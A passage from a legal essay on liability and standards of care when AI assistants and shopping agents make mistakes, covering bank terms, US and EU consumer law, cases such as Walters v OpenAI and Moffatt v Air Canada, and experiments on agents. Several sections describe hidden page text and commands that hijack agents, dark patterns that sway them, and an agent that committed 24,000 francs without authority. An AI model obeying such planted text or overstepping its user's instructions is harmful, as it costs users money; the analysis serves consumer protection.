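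Citi also exempts the AI tools it offers through its own website and app. If delegating in itself called for more care, a customer would owe that care whichever company had built the agent. The exemption makes better sense as a matter of control, because Citi can test and restrict its own software but not another company's. Being less able to prevent a loss is a respectable reason for the bank to refuse the risk, but it does not make the customer careless.

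American Express has taken the opposite course with Agent Purchase Protection, which extends its safeguards to purchases that AI agents make. Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce* describes the protection as part of a system also meant to verify what the user intended. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, from November 2026, says that no other credit card provider covers incorrect purchases by AI. If the verification works, it weakens the claim that only the user can know what she wanted.

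### The American rules on unauthorised payments

In the United States, Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, limits how much a consumer can lose when money leaves her bank account without permission. Backbase, a banking software company, says the limit is $50 if she reports the problem within two days and rises towards unlimited liability the longer the fraud goes unreported.

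Under the official commentary on the regulation, a customer's carelessness does not increase her liability. The limit depends solely on how promptly she notifies the bank. A customer who writes her PIN on her debit card keeps the same protection as one who memorises it, and a bank cannot raise her liability by putting a higher figure in its agreement. The only care the rules require is that she read her statements and report problems.

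This protection covers only unauthorised transfers, which generally exclude transfers by someone the customer gave access to. The commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the customer's permission. The customer is fully liable for those transfers until she tells the bank that the person no longer has her permission. As 송 notes, the examples are all people, and it seems no court or regulator has yet tested whether the rule also applies to software.

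The wording of Regulation E also poses a difficulty, because it defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A court could treat the provider as the person to whom the customer gave access, or it could treat the agent as the customer's own tool, in which case she made the transfer herself. Either way, she would probably bear the loss if the agent had simply misunderstood her, so Citi's terms may add little to existing law on this point.

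The case is different if a hacker steals the customer's login details from an agent, because the customer never gave the hacker access. Under the commentary, transfers are unauthorised when someone obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery. Citi would still treat the hacker's transfers as authorised. Since the Act does not let customers sign away its protection, this looks like the most vulnerable part of Section H. A bank could reply that the customer created the danger by ignoring its warning, but that is an argument about negligence, which the commentary excludes.

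Separate rules cover credit cards, but they leave a similar gap. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* explains that American consumers can dispute unauthorised charges and certain billing errors, but that banks say a charge may stand if the customer authorised the AI to buy, even if it misunderstood her.

These disputes are likely to reach the courts. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* lists two open questions for banks: how to confirm that an agent has authority to act, and who bears the loss when it gets something wrong. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) says that in December 2026 regulators were reportedly examining whether the banks' liability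 policies were unfair to customers.

### The providers' instructions to verify

The companies that build assistants ask users for a different kind of care, which is to check the assistant's work. In March 2023, OpenAI's terms of use said that users should evaluate the accuracy of output as appropriate for their purpose. By December 2024, the terms required users to do so before using or sharing output, with human review where appropriate. In its 2025 consumer terms, Anthropic told users not to rely on outputs or actions without independently confirming their accuracy.

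Such a clause suits a chatbot better than an agent. The man with the medicine can check the answer against the packet before he takes any, but Ana can check a purchase in advance only if her agent stops to ask.

A company cannot set the legal standard of care simply by writing it into a clause. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. It also provides that consumers do not accept a risk merely because they agreed to, or knew about, a term that tries to exclude liability for negligence. A court could still treat the clause as a warning when it considers contributory negligence, and the UK taskforce does count it against users if they disregard a system's warnings. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, however, a Canadian tribunal did not expect a passenger to check the chatbot's answer against another page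 of the airline's website.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

An American court has used warnings of this kind to decide what a reasonable person would believe. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed. ABA Journal reports that he first gave it a link, which ChatGPT said it could not open. After further queries it produced a summary anyway, in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was falsely accused of embezzling money from the foundation.

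Riehl had good reasons to doubt ChatGPT's summary. The law professor Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, notes that Riehl was on the foundation's board, had seen several of OpenAI's disclaimers and knew that chatbots make things up. He also knew that his version of ChatGPT only had information from before the foundation filed the suit. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) adds that he already knew about the lawsuit and established within an hour and a half of further research that the summary was untrue. He never published it. OpenAI pointed out in a court filing that Riehl had written in the chat that the output was false and had nothing to do with the complaint.

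Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial. *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) describes three independent grounds for the ruling. Two were that Walters had not shown fault on OpenAI's part and had no damages to recover. The third was the judge's finding, quoted in Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), that "a reasonable reader in [the journalist]'s position" could not have understood ChatGPT's output as describing actual facts, which Georgia law requires for defamation. She relied partly on ChatGPT having "repeatedly warned" the journalist, Riehl, of its inaccuracies, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025).

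The words "in the journalist's position" limit the ruling considerably, because the imagined reader knows everything Riehl knew, including the disclaimers he had seen and the earlier mistakes he had experienced. Someone who asked one question and got a fluent answer, without ever having heard of Walters or the lawsuit, would have been in a different position. The decision also comes from a trial court in one state, so other courts need not follow it.

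The assumption that the reader is sceptical helped OpenAI here, as the assumption that the average consumer is attentive helps a trader. It disadvantaged Walters, who had not asked ChatGPT for the summary and had no chance to check it. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes his brief, which compared the company to a "neighborhood gossip" who spreads a story after admitting that it may not be true. That complaint is fair when applied to a general disclaimer, but less fair when applied to ChatGPT's reply that it could not open the link, because that reply gave Riehl a specific reason to distrust the summary that followed.

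### When checking takes as long as the task

Riehl needed up to ninety minutes to find out that a summary was false, even though he was already familiar with the lawsuit. Reading the complaint would probably have been quicker. If the law required every user to check summaries as he did, people would have little reason to ask an assistant for them. A traveller would likewise gain little from using an agent if she had to reopen every fare page it had read.

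Defenders of the stricter view can answer that users can take care without checking everything. Some precautions take a few minutes to set up and then apply to every later task. Kiplinger reports several, such as giving the AI read-only access, setting up a separate account with a limited balance for the agent, and turning on real-time alerts. KSL reports that Visa is building payment systems for agents with spending limits and approval controls. Checking can also be much faster than doing the task. For example, a user might only have to read one confirmation email after an agent has compared fifty flights.

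This answer works well for some tasks and poorly for others. A spending limit protects Ana from a 4,000-euro ticket but not from a non-refundable one within her budget. If a summary of a forty-page contract leaves out a clause, she can find the omission only by reading the contract. The objection therefore defeats a duty to verify everything, which Citi's monitoring term and providers' broadest clauses come close to imposing, but not a duty to take easy precautions and to look harder when a mistake would be serious. Whether users or companies can take those precautions more easily is a separate question.

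### Warnings that nobody reads

The stricter view also assumes that users know about the risk. Many people agree to terms without opening them, so a warning there cannot help them spot mistakes. Users who do read that an assistant can be wrong still do not know which answers are wrong.

One reply is that people know AI makes mistakes without reading the small print. KSL cites a Visa survey in which only 23% of American consumers trusted generative AI to handle their payments. That suggests widespread caution, but people can distrust AI in general and still believe a particular answer that sounds right.

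A legal reply is that the law did not lower its standard for Mrs Weston, the learner driver, so it can expect users to heed a warning whether or not they read it. But the rule in her case ensured compensation for the person she injured. When only the user is harmed, a standard the user cannot meet leaves them with the loss and spares the company that wrote the warning.

It is better to weigh warnings by when they appear and how specific they are. If the assistant warns, just before summarising a document, that it could not open it, the user knows what to check while she still can. A line at the bottom of every chat appears under good and bad answers alike, so it should count for little, and a clause in the terms of use should count for even less. Courts would then have a reason to expect more care from someone like Riehl without expecting it from everybody who has clicked "I agree".

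### Ana's booking under the stricter view

Ana met much of the standard this view sets, since her instructions were clear and included a price limit. But she did not require the agent to ask before paying, and she did not read the confirmation email. A court that took the stricter view could reduce her damages against the provider for the missing approval step, even if most travellers leave that setting off, and for the unread email if she could still have cancelled. It is fair to fault her for the email, since reading it would have taken a minute. The approval step is a weaker criticism for a purchase of this size, because it comes close to blaming her for delegating at all. If her account were with Citi and the agent had logged in to pay, the bank would not help her, since it would treat the payment as authorised. Regulation E would probably not help either, because she had given the agent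 permission to spend her money, and it bought the wrong ticket. That would leave her with a claim against the provider, which may well have told her in its terms to check the agent's work.

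## The view that people who delegate need more protection

A term requiring users to check an assistant's answers assumes that they have some reason to doubt the answers and a better source to compare them with. In 2022 a Canadian airline passenger had neither, and a tribunal later made the airline pay for its chatbot's mistake. The case supports the wider argument that relying on an assistant is often reasonable, that the company running it has often encouraged people to do so, and that people who rely on it are less likely to notice its mistakes. On this view, the law should require less care from people who delegate, or more from the companies that deal with them.

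### A bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, where the airline stated that it did not consider such requests after the trip.

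Moffatt bought two full-price tickets for a little over 1,600 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduced rate six days after the death, but the airline refused. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the chatbot had also linked to the right page.

A claimant alleging negligent misrepresentation has to prove that it was reasonable to rely on the statement, so Moffatt's own care was part of the claim rather than a ground for reducing the damages later. Air Canada argued that the correct information was available on its site. The tribunal said the airline had not explained why the linked page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know which was right, and received $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

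The case supports only a limited conclusion, because both statements came from the same company, which knew its own policy and could have corrected the chatbot. The airline also defended itself badly, relying on contract terms it never produced and giving no information about what kind of chatbot it was. If Moffatt had asked another company's general-purpose assistant, the tribunal's question would have been easy to answer, because an airline's own page is a better source on its fares than another company's software. Reliance might still have been reasonable if, for instance, the provider had advertised its assistant as a way to book travel without reading airline websites, but then the provider, not the airline, would have invited that reliance.

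### How *Compass Banca* lets biases count

EU consumer law usually addresses the same problem by judging traders' conduct against the standard of the average consumer. In its *Compass Banca* ruling of November 2024, the Court of Justice considered how alert this hypothetical consumer is.

Compass Banca, an Italian bank, offered people an optional insurance contract when they signed for a loan, partly for risks unrelated to the loan. The Italian competition authority found that many customers took the loan and the insurance for a single, inseparable offer. It attributed this to framing, a bias in which the way a choice is presented changes what people choose. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, report that the authority fined the bank 4.7 million euros and wanted it to leave seven days between the two signatures. The authority treated the matter as more serious because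 people who ask for loans often need money quickly.

The bank appealed, and Italy's Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer was still *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational buyer of economic theory. The Court replied that the average consumer is only "reasonably" well-informed and "reasonably" observant, and can therefore have cognitive biases. As CERRE quotes the ruling, the test is not "supposed to be merely a theoretical exercise".

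A regulator must establish that, in the particular situation, the bias is likely to affect even a reasonably well-informed and observant person enough to materially distort their behaviour. A risk that a bias might be present is not enough. IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a summary of the judgment, adds that offering a loan and unrelated insurance together is not always unfair, even without a cooling-off period. An authority can demand such a period from a particular trader only after finding that trader's practice unfair, and only if no less restrictive measure would work as well.

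Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output over one's own judgment, is an obvious candidate for this treatment. Suppose an online electrical shop's assistant recommends an expensive warranty with every washing machine. Under *Compass Banca*, a regulator could argue that attentive shoppers accept the warranty because an assistant recommends it, and would have declined it on an ordinary page. The regulator would need evidence, perhaps from an experiment comparing the assistant with the page. Hinrichs and De Hert think the threshold is rather high and expect national courts to apply it differently.

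The ruling is less useful to someone whose assistant makes a mistake. It concerns unfair practices by traders, and a trader who publishes a clear page has not exploited a bias just because the buyer's software misread the page. But the assistant's provider is also a trader, so its design choices could be unfair to its own users.

### Digital vulnerability

Some scholars think the Court should have gone further. They see vulnerability online as an ordinary condition that companies help to create, and think the law should stop treating it as a feature of a few groups. BEUC's *Digital fairness for consumers* (2024) traces this theory of digital vulnerability to a 2021 study for the same organisation by Natali Helberger, Hans Micklitz and four other scholars, who called the vulnerability "structural, architectural and universal". They considered it structural because the company knows far more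 about the customer than she knows about it, architectural because the design of the website or app determines what she sees first and how hard it is to refuse, and universal because anybody can be tired, lonely or short of money when they encounter such a design.

The existing rule on vulnerable consumers considers which group a buyer belongs to. Under the theory of digital vulnerability, a regulator would instead examine how a design affects whoever uses it. A healthy 40-year-old accountant belongs to no protected group. But if an app detects that she spends more after midnight and holds back its offers until then, she is vulnerable to that app, though perhaps not to her local shop.

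Assistants fit the theory rather well. A person usually asks one because she doesn't know the answer, so she is poorly placed to judge the reply. The provider may also have a long record of what she has asked. In *Agentic AI and consumers*, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (2026) warns that personalisation of this kind could make it harder for users to see when an agent is steering them. It describes this as a risk that the agent is not a "faithful servant".

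CERRE accepts much of the description but rejects the conclusion that every online consumer is a vulnerable consumer, because that would make the category legally irrelevant. Apple, TikTok and Temu were among the companies that gave the project support or input, though they had no responsibility for its contents. The objection is still sound, because a lower benchmark applied to everybody would become the new ordinary benchmark, and children would lose their special protection.

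This objection is weaker against rules that don't classify the buyer at all. DSA Observatory (2026), a policy brief on the coming EU reform, proposes that exploiting digital vulnerability should be a breach of professional diligence, the skill and care that a trader owes to consumers. A court could then judge the company's conduct without changing the definition of the vulnerable consumer. This seems the better way to apply the theory to assistants, because the theory describes what companies do more precisely than who their customers are.

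### Attempts to rewrite the average consumer

Others wanted to change the benchmark itself. The European Commission had conceded in a 2024 review a "growing mismatch" between the average consumer and how people behave online. The Dutch consumer regulator, the ACM, asked for a new definition based on research into how people decide, and wanted the limits of human rationality to be "the anchor point for businesses" when they comply with the law. In the sentence it later proposed about limited time and mental bandwidth, the ACM added that consumers "often rely on heuristics", or rules of thumb. Conventus Law reports that the regulator welcomed *Compass Banca* but thought it insufficient.

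The two approaches differ mainly in what kind of buyer the court assumes at the start of a case. After *Compass Banca*, a court presumes that the buyer is attentive until somebody produces behavioural evidence to the contrary. Under the Dutch definition, the court would start from a hurried buyer who takes shortcuts, such as following an assistant that is usually right. A trader would then find it harder to defend against a complaint by arguing that a careful buyer would have read the page herself.

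BEUC asked for the definition of the average consumer to reflect everybody's potential vulnerability online. It also asked for a change to the burden of proof, so that businesses would have to show they had complied once consumers pointed to possible misconduct. BEUC noted that current rules assume human decision-making, and asked the EU to examine how they apply when software makes or alters contracts and to protect consumers against "unexpected AI actions". That protection would help people like Ana more directly than any new definition of the average consumer, because her agent's action was unexpected and the airline's page was not misleading.

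DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology industry trade association, objected that existing law already covers manipulative design and that a new definition of the average consumer would be vague and would unsettle established EU law. The existing definition, which uses the word "reasonably" twice, is not precise either. But the objection has some force against the Dutch sentence, which describes how people think but not how much inattention a court should forgive. Two judges could agree that shoppers rely on rules of thumb and still disagree about whether a particular shopper should have scrolled down.

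### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation to replace the 2005 directive. It keeps the directive's general ban on unfair practices and its benchmark of the average consumer, so the reformers did not get their new definition. BEUC still backed the proposal in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), a statement issued on the eve of publication. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, so the text may change.

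Article 5(3), on vulnerable consumers, does change. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new list of vulnerabilities keeps age and credulity from the directive, replaces infirmity with disability, and adds any specific misfortune or circumstance serious enough to "impair the consumer's judgment". The drafters took this addition from the directive's rules on aggressive selling, where it describes a weakness that a trader knowingly exploits.

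Other articles would protect consumers whether or not they are vulnerable. Article 10 would forbid any trader with an online interface to design it in a way likely to deceive or manipulate people. But Article 13, on personalised prices, would apply only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable, and traders would not need to collect extra data to find out. The blog notes that a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities was the preferred option in the Commission's own impact assessment, but the article on advertising does not include one.

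The proposal also contains rules on AI agents that act for consumers, and these rules depend on how well people supervise the agents. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, published the same day as the proposal, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) praised parts of it but left open whether it would protect people well where agents are involved.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, was more critical. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, by its policy adviser Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), welcomed a blacklist of ten deceptive designs but complained that the proposal still leaves people to protect themselves. Her main example is addictive design. The Commission recognises that features such as autoplay and endless scrolling can encourage compulsive use, but its proposal mostly requires companies to let people turn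 them off. The Commission considered having them off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly out of concern for business models and the consumer's experience. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted people to have to opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal expects the settings to become like cookie banners, so tiresome that people blame the law.

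She also criticises the new Article 5(3), under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough". She argues that exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can change how a person responds to pressure, and that companies infer these states from behaviour and adapt to them. Many of these states are temporary and fairly mild, so it would be hard to show that they meet a test of gravity.

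Her criticism of the off switch applies to assistants too. A setting that makes an agent ask before it pays protects only the people who find it and leave it on, who would probably have read the confirmation email anyway.

### Whether relying on an assistant counts as vulnerability

Under the old wording, the user of an assistant would have to belong to an identifiable group that is especially susceptible to a practice. Some practices would meet that part of the test. For example, a shop might put text on its page that people cannot see but that software reads as an instruction to buy the most expensive model. This harms only people who shop through an assistant, and the shop plainly foresees the harm because it wrote the text for assistants.

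Delegation does not fit easily among the causes of vulnerability the directive lists, which include infirmity, age and credulity. Using software is not an infirmity and has nothing to do with age. Credulity comes closest, but a person who trusts an assistant that has booked her last thirty trips correctly is drawing a sensible conclusion from experience. CERRE notes that the Commission has said the list is not exhaustive and can cover vulnerability that depends on context. A court that agreed could add delegation to the list, though it would have to supply most of the reasoning itself.

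The new wording expressly names circumstances, but this helps users less than it first appears to, because the circumstance must be specific and grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. Handing a booking to an agent is an everyday act that doesn't impair the user's judgment, even though she isn't applying that judgment to the fare page. The word "misfortune" next to "circumstance" also suggests that the drafters had bereavement or serious illness in mind. Moffatt, who was booking on the day of a grandmother's death, might well qualify because of the death, but not because of the chatbot.

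The new wording could even make things slightly harder, because a court would find it awkward to add a mild, context-dependent vulnerability to a list whose last item requires gravity. British law is more open, since the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 includes "the circumstances they are in" among the possible causes of consumers' vulnerability and sets no threshold of gravity. Under that wording, a user could at least argue that sending an agent is a circumstance that makes her susceptible to text written for agents.

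A healthy adult who delegates her shopping is therefore probably not a vulnerable consumer under either EU text. For most users, the better arguments are that a practice would mislead even the average consumer, who also has biases, or that the company breached its own duty of care.

### Agents for people who find markets hard

The Competition and Markets Authority's report complicates the case for protection because it presents agents as a possible remedy for vulnerability as well as a source of it. Finding a better energy tariff, cancelling a forgotten subscription and pursuing a complaint all take time and concentration. Households with little time, confidence or capacity to deal with companies find these tasks hardest and get worse deals as a result. An agent that monitored prices and switched suppliers within limits its user set could help these households more than it would help confident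 shoppers who already compare tariffs.

The same report warns that users may defer too readily to automated decisions and, over time, become less able to scrutinise them or notice errors. This warning is partly about loss of skill, on which there is now some experimental evidence. If the warning is right, the people with the most to gain from delegating are also the most exposed. Somebody who turned to an agent because she found tariffs confusing is unlikely to notice if it chose a bad one, and she may have fewer savings to absorb the loss.

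A strict duty to check would therefore take the benefit away from those who need it most. In its example of a shopping and finance agent, the authority places nearly all the safeguards on the business. The agent should disclose its limits and any commercial incentives, and get the user's confirmation before high-risk actions. The business should monitor complaints, keep good records and accept clear liability "if agent acts outside customer instructions". These are suggestions for companies, and the authority opposes "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation". But it also says that British consumer law applies whether people or AI systems make the decisions, so a business whose agent misleads a user would probably be in breach.

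The benefits are still mostly predictions. In March 2026 the authority found that most agents available to consumers were limited in scope and asked for confirmation before acting. It was cautious throughout about the prospect of lower prices.

### Britain's refund rule for bank fraud

Britain already has a scheme that expects some care from ordinary people and less from vulnerable ones. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to refund customers whom a fraudster tricks into sending money to an account in the UK. These customers authorised the payments themselves, so in the United States Regulation E usually wouldn't protect them. The Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule, capped refunds at £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half.

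The regulator's consumer standard of caution requires the customer to pay attention to warnings from her bank or the police, report the fraud promptly, answer reasonable questions and agree to a police report. She loses her refund for falling short of this standard only if the bank proves that she did so through gross negligence. This means a very significant degree of carelessness and is much harder to prove than ordinary negligence. Banks may also deduct up to £100 from each claim.

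Neither the standard nor the deduction applies to a vulnerable customer. To decide whether a customer is vulnerable, the bank has to ask whether her circumstances at the time, such as illness, bereavement or low confidence with money, affected her ability to protect herself from this particular fraud. There is no fixed list of vulnerable groups. A retired professor may be vulnerable in the month after his wife's death but not a year later. This test is close to what scholars of digital vulnerability want, and a bank employee can apply it to an actual claim.

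The rule also takes a sensible approach to warnings, which count against the customer only if the bank told her that the payment in question was likely to be a fraud. A general notice that fraud exists is not enough. For an agent, the equivalent would be a message that the fare it is about to buy does not match the user's instructions.

A comparable scheme for agents would require the provider to refund a loss when the agent departed from the user's instructions, unless the user had ignored a specific warning or been grossly careless in some other way. People whose circumstances left them unable to check would get the refund even then. Nobody has enacted such a scheme, and the comparison with banks is imperfect. Banks refund money lost to crime, whereas most complaints about agents will concern honest mistakes, including disputes over what the user meant. The existing rule may not even cover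 fraud against an agent. It protects consumers who have been deceived, and it is unclear whether a user has been deceived when a fake shop fools her agent while she is asleep.

### Paternalism and carelessness

Critics can object that extra protection treats adults as incapable. On their view, a person who chooses to delegate has weighed the time she saves against the chance of a mistake, and a law that keeps shielding her from the consequences will make assistants more expensive or more cautious. A provider that fears claims from vulnerable users might turn them away, or make its agent ask for approval so often that it is no longer worth using. The households that the British regulator hopes to help would lose the most.

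The objection is serious for rules that limit what people may do, and less so for rules about who pays afterwards. The British refund rule lets customers send their money where they like. Even the Italian authority's seven-day gap would have delayed only the insurance, not the loan. An agent that pauses before an unusual or irreversible purchase interferes with its user about as much as a shop assistant who asks a customer whether she is sure. Classing everyone who uses an assistant as vulnerable would be more intrusive, and also inaccurate, because many people delegate for convenience and could check the assistant's work themselves.

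A second objection is that extra protection for people who delegate rewards carelessness. Suppose two travellers want refundable tickets. One reads the fare page herself and misses the line about refunds, while the other uses an AI agent that misses it. If the law excuses only the second, it protects the traveller who took less trouble. This objection is convincing when applied to the airline's liability. The airline published the same page for both and invited neither to use an agent, so it should owe them the same.

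That argument does not apply to the provider. The second traveller paid the provider for a service, or at least accepted its offer to do the job, and the service failed. Holding the provider to its offer rewards her no more than a refund for a bad car repair rewards someone who can't repair cars. The provider can still argue that a user was grossly careless, and a small deduction like the banks' £100 would give users a reason to check what their agents buy.

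Relying on an assistant does not excuse a user who harms somebody else. The homeowner who removed a wall on an assistant's advice may have a good claim against the provider because she relied on that advice, but her reliance is not a defence against her neighbour's claim.

### Ana's booking with more protection

Ana would gain little against the airline under this view. Its page was legible and it did nothing to encourage her to send an agent, so she has no bias to complain of under *Compass Banca*, and she is unlikely to count as vulnerable under either version of Article 5(3). The EU's 14-day right to withdraw from online purchases doesn't cover flights. Her claim against the provider would be much stronger, because it offered to do her booking, she told the agent exactly what she wanted, and the agent bought something else. If the British refund rule were the model, failing to read a confirmation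 email would be ordinary carelessness at most, so she should recover the fare, perhaps with a small deduction. It could be gross negligence, however, to ignore a message from the provider saying that the ticket was non-refundable, contrary to her instructions, and that she had until midnight to cancel. The exception would be if, like Moffatt, she was booking on the day of a death in the family and was in no state to read her messages.

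## The view that the assistant's competence should set the standard

Ana never opened the fare page, but her agent processed its text, including the line about refunds. A court could ask whether a competent agent reading that text would have recognised the fare as the wrong one. The views so far instead concern how careful Ana should have been, or how much protection she needs.

A court could judge the assistant alone, much as it would judge a human travel agent Ana had hired. Or it could judge the user and the assistant together, and ask what a reasonable person with a reasonable assistant would have done. The joint standard suits people who share the work, such as a lawyer who drafts with a chatbot and then reads the result. It is also demanding, because an ideal pair would notice whatever either of them could notice. The software would find the clause on page thirty-eight, and the user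 would remember that she is moving house in May and may need to cancel. The choice hardly matters for Ana, because she gave one instruction and left the rest to the agent.

### An average test for AI buyers

Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, asked in 2025 whether the EU needs a test for the average AI buyer alongside the one for the average consumer. EU consumer law assumes that a human decides what to buy. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), a paper for CERRE, Busch expects ordinary shoppers to share the market with "augmented consumers", who ask ChatGPT or Claude for help, and with agents that buy on their own. American lawyers have the same problem. Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026) quotes the consultant Ceren Canal Aruoba asking, "is the reasonable consumer still the decision maker?"

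In some respects, software comes closer than people do to the well-informed, observant and circumspect buyer of the egg case. An agent can read every disclosure that EU law requires, and it doesn't forget to cancel a free trial. Busch presumes that it is immune to emotional advertising and to "confirm shaming", the practice of wording the option to refuse so that the customer feels guilty.

However, language models reproduce some human errors of reasoning. In one study that Busch cites, they showed human-like biases such as risk aversion in half of the experiments and seemed less biased in the other half. These biases may come from human-written text or from the human feedback that companies use in training. A model's risk tolerance also changes with its instructions, so there is no stable level to average. Agents also have weaknesses that people lack. A seller can alter a product photo imperceptibly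 so that the software misreads what it shows, or hide commands in a web page that hijack the agent.

Busch left the question open because researchers knew too little about how AI buyers behave. In 2026 he still found the research inconclusive and called agents' resistance to manipulative design "a plausible but unproven benefit".

### How AI buyers choose

Several experiments now give part of an answer, though they mostly used models from 2024 and 2025. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested six agents on 700 web tasks containing dark patterns, which are designs that push people towards a choice they did not intend, such as a pre-ticked box for premium shipping. On the 600 tasks that the researchers generated, the designs worked on the agents between 59.6% and 78.5% of the time, and on people 31% of the time. Without the designs, the agents completed almost every task. Larger models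 tended to be more susceptible, so newer models will not necessarily do better.

Agents and people also fell for different tricks. Slipping extra costs into the basket worked on people 54.5% of the time and on the most resistant agents 50% of the time. But claims about what other customers were buying worked on people 18% of the time and on agents 60% to 94% of the time. False urgency, which Busch thought agents might resist, worked on every agent at least twice as often as on people.

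Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, put a money value on this kind of influence. They showed models two matched products, added a sentence to the description of one, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. In six of the conditions they tested, models chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, yet the value of that sentence ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. A claim that 10,000 customers chose a product may be real evidence of quality, so a buyer who pays more for it isn't necessarily making a mistake. One of the largest premiums is harder to defend, because it came from describing the same return rate as nine in ten buyers keeping the product instead of one in ten returning it.

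An average AI buyer would be hard to define. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three models shop on a mock website. All three preferred the top row of products, but GPT-4.1 leaned towards the left-hand column and Claude Sonnet 4 towards the two middle columns. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. An average of these models would not describe any of them, and someone would have to recalculate it after each update.

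But the EU's average consumer isn't a statistical average either, and a court could decide what a competent agent ought to do. On the mock website, the newest models made almost no errors when the researchers told them to keep to a budget or buy a particular colour or brand. Yet GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the price difference was small. It seems fair to require any agent to follow explicit instructions as a minimum, but less fair to require it to find the very best deal.

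### Letting traders presume a better-informed buyer

The effect of such a benchmark depends on whose conduct a court judges with it. Suppose a court decided, in a case against a trader, that the average consumer now shops with an assistant. That consumer would read all forty pages of the terms, so a trader who mentioned a cancellation charge on page thirty-eight would have informed her, and real buyers would lose protection.

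Traders can make a respectable argument for this view. EU law makes them supply long lists of information that hardly anybody reads, and if software now reads it for the customer, the information finally serves its purpose. Busch considered whether the law might even require fewer disclosures when an agent does the buying. He rejected the idea because each consumer's protection would then depend on how capable her agent was. He preferred that traders publish richer, machine-readable information, which agents could filter for their users.

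The experiments on dark patterns also give traders reason to be wary of this standard. A court that based its benchmark on AI buyers would have to account for their weaknesses as well as their strengths. It might excuse small type, but it might also have to condemn popularity claims that most human shoppers would ignore.

A rule can address those weaknesses without inventing an average AI buyer. *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) announced model rules adopted that April by the European Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts proposals for European legislators. Article 23(a) would forbid a business to design its online interface in a way likely to distort an assistant's ability to perform its functions. The drafters, who included Busch, modelled it on the EU's ban on dark patterns on online platforms, which protects people's ability to make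 "free and informed decisions". They left that phrase out, so no court would have to rule on whether software decides anything freely.

### Making providers meet a standard of skill

Users gain protection if a court applies the benchmark to the company behind the assistant. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" for developers, based partly on the case of Sebastian Heyneman. He asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

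Yao compares Heyneman to someone who hires an independent contractor. A client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods, and asking for meetings does not authorise a five-figure payment. The developer, or the company that deployed the agent, could therefore be liable for letting it make such a commitment without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly let the agent sign contracts at its own discretion.

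Under Yao's standard, an agent would have to describe any high-risk action and get the user's confirmation before taking it. It would also have to show its sources and how uncertain it is, and check during long tasks that it is still doing what the user asked. The developer or deployer would have to keep tamper-evident records of what the agent did. A judge could check for these features without deciding whether a particular output was reasonable. But an agent with all of them could still buy the wrong ticket, so the standard also needs to require that the agent do its job competently. Yao concedes that users may get used to requests for confirmation, which would weaken that safeguard.

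The agent's records could decide many disputes. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that they are the only record of the terms displayed at the moment of purchase. If Ana's provider kept no log and the airline later changed its page, neither she nor the airline could easily prove what the page had shown that day. Yao would let courts count a missing log against the company that controlled the logging.

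### Making providers loyal

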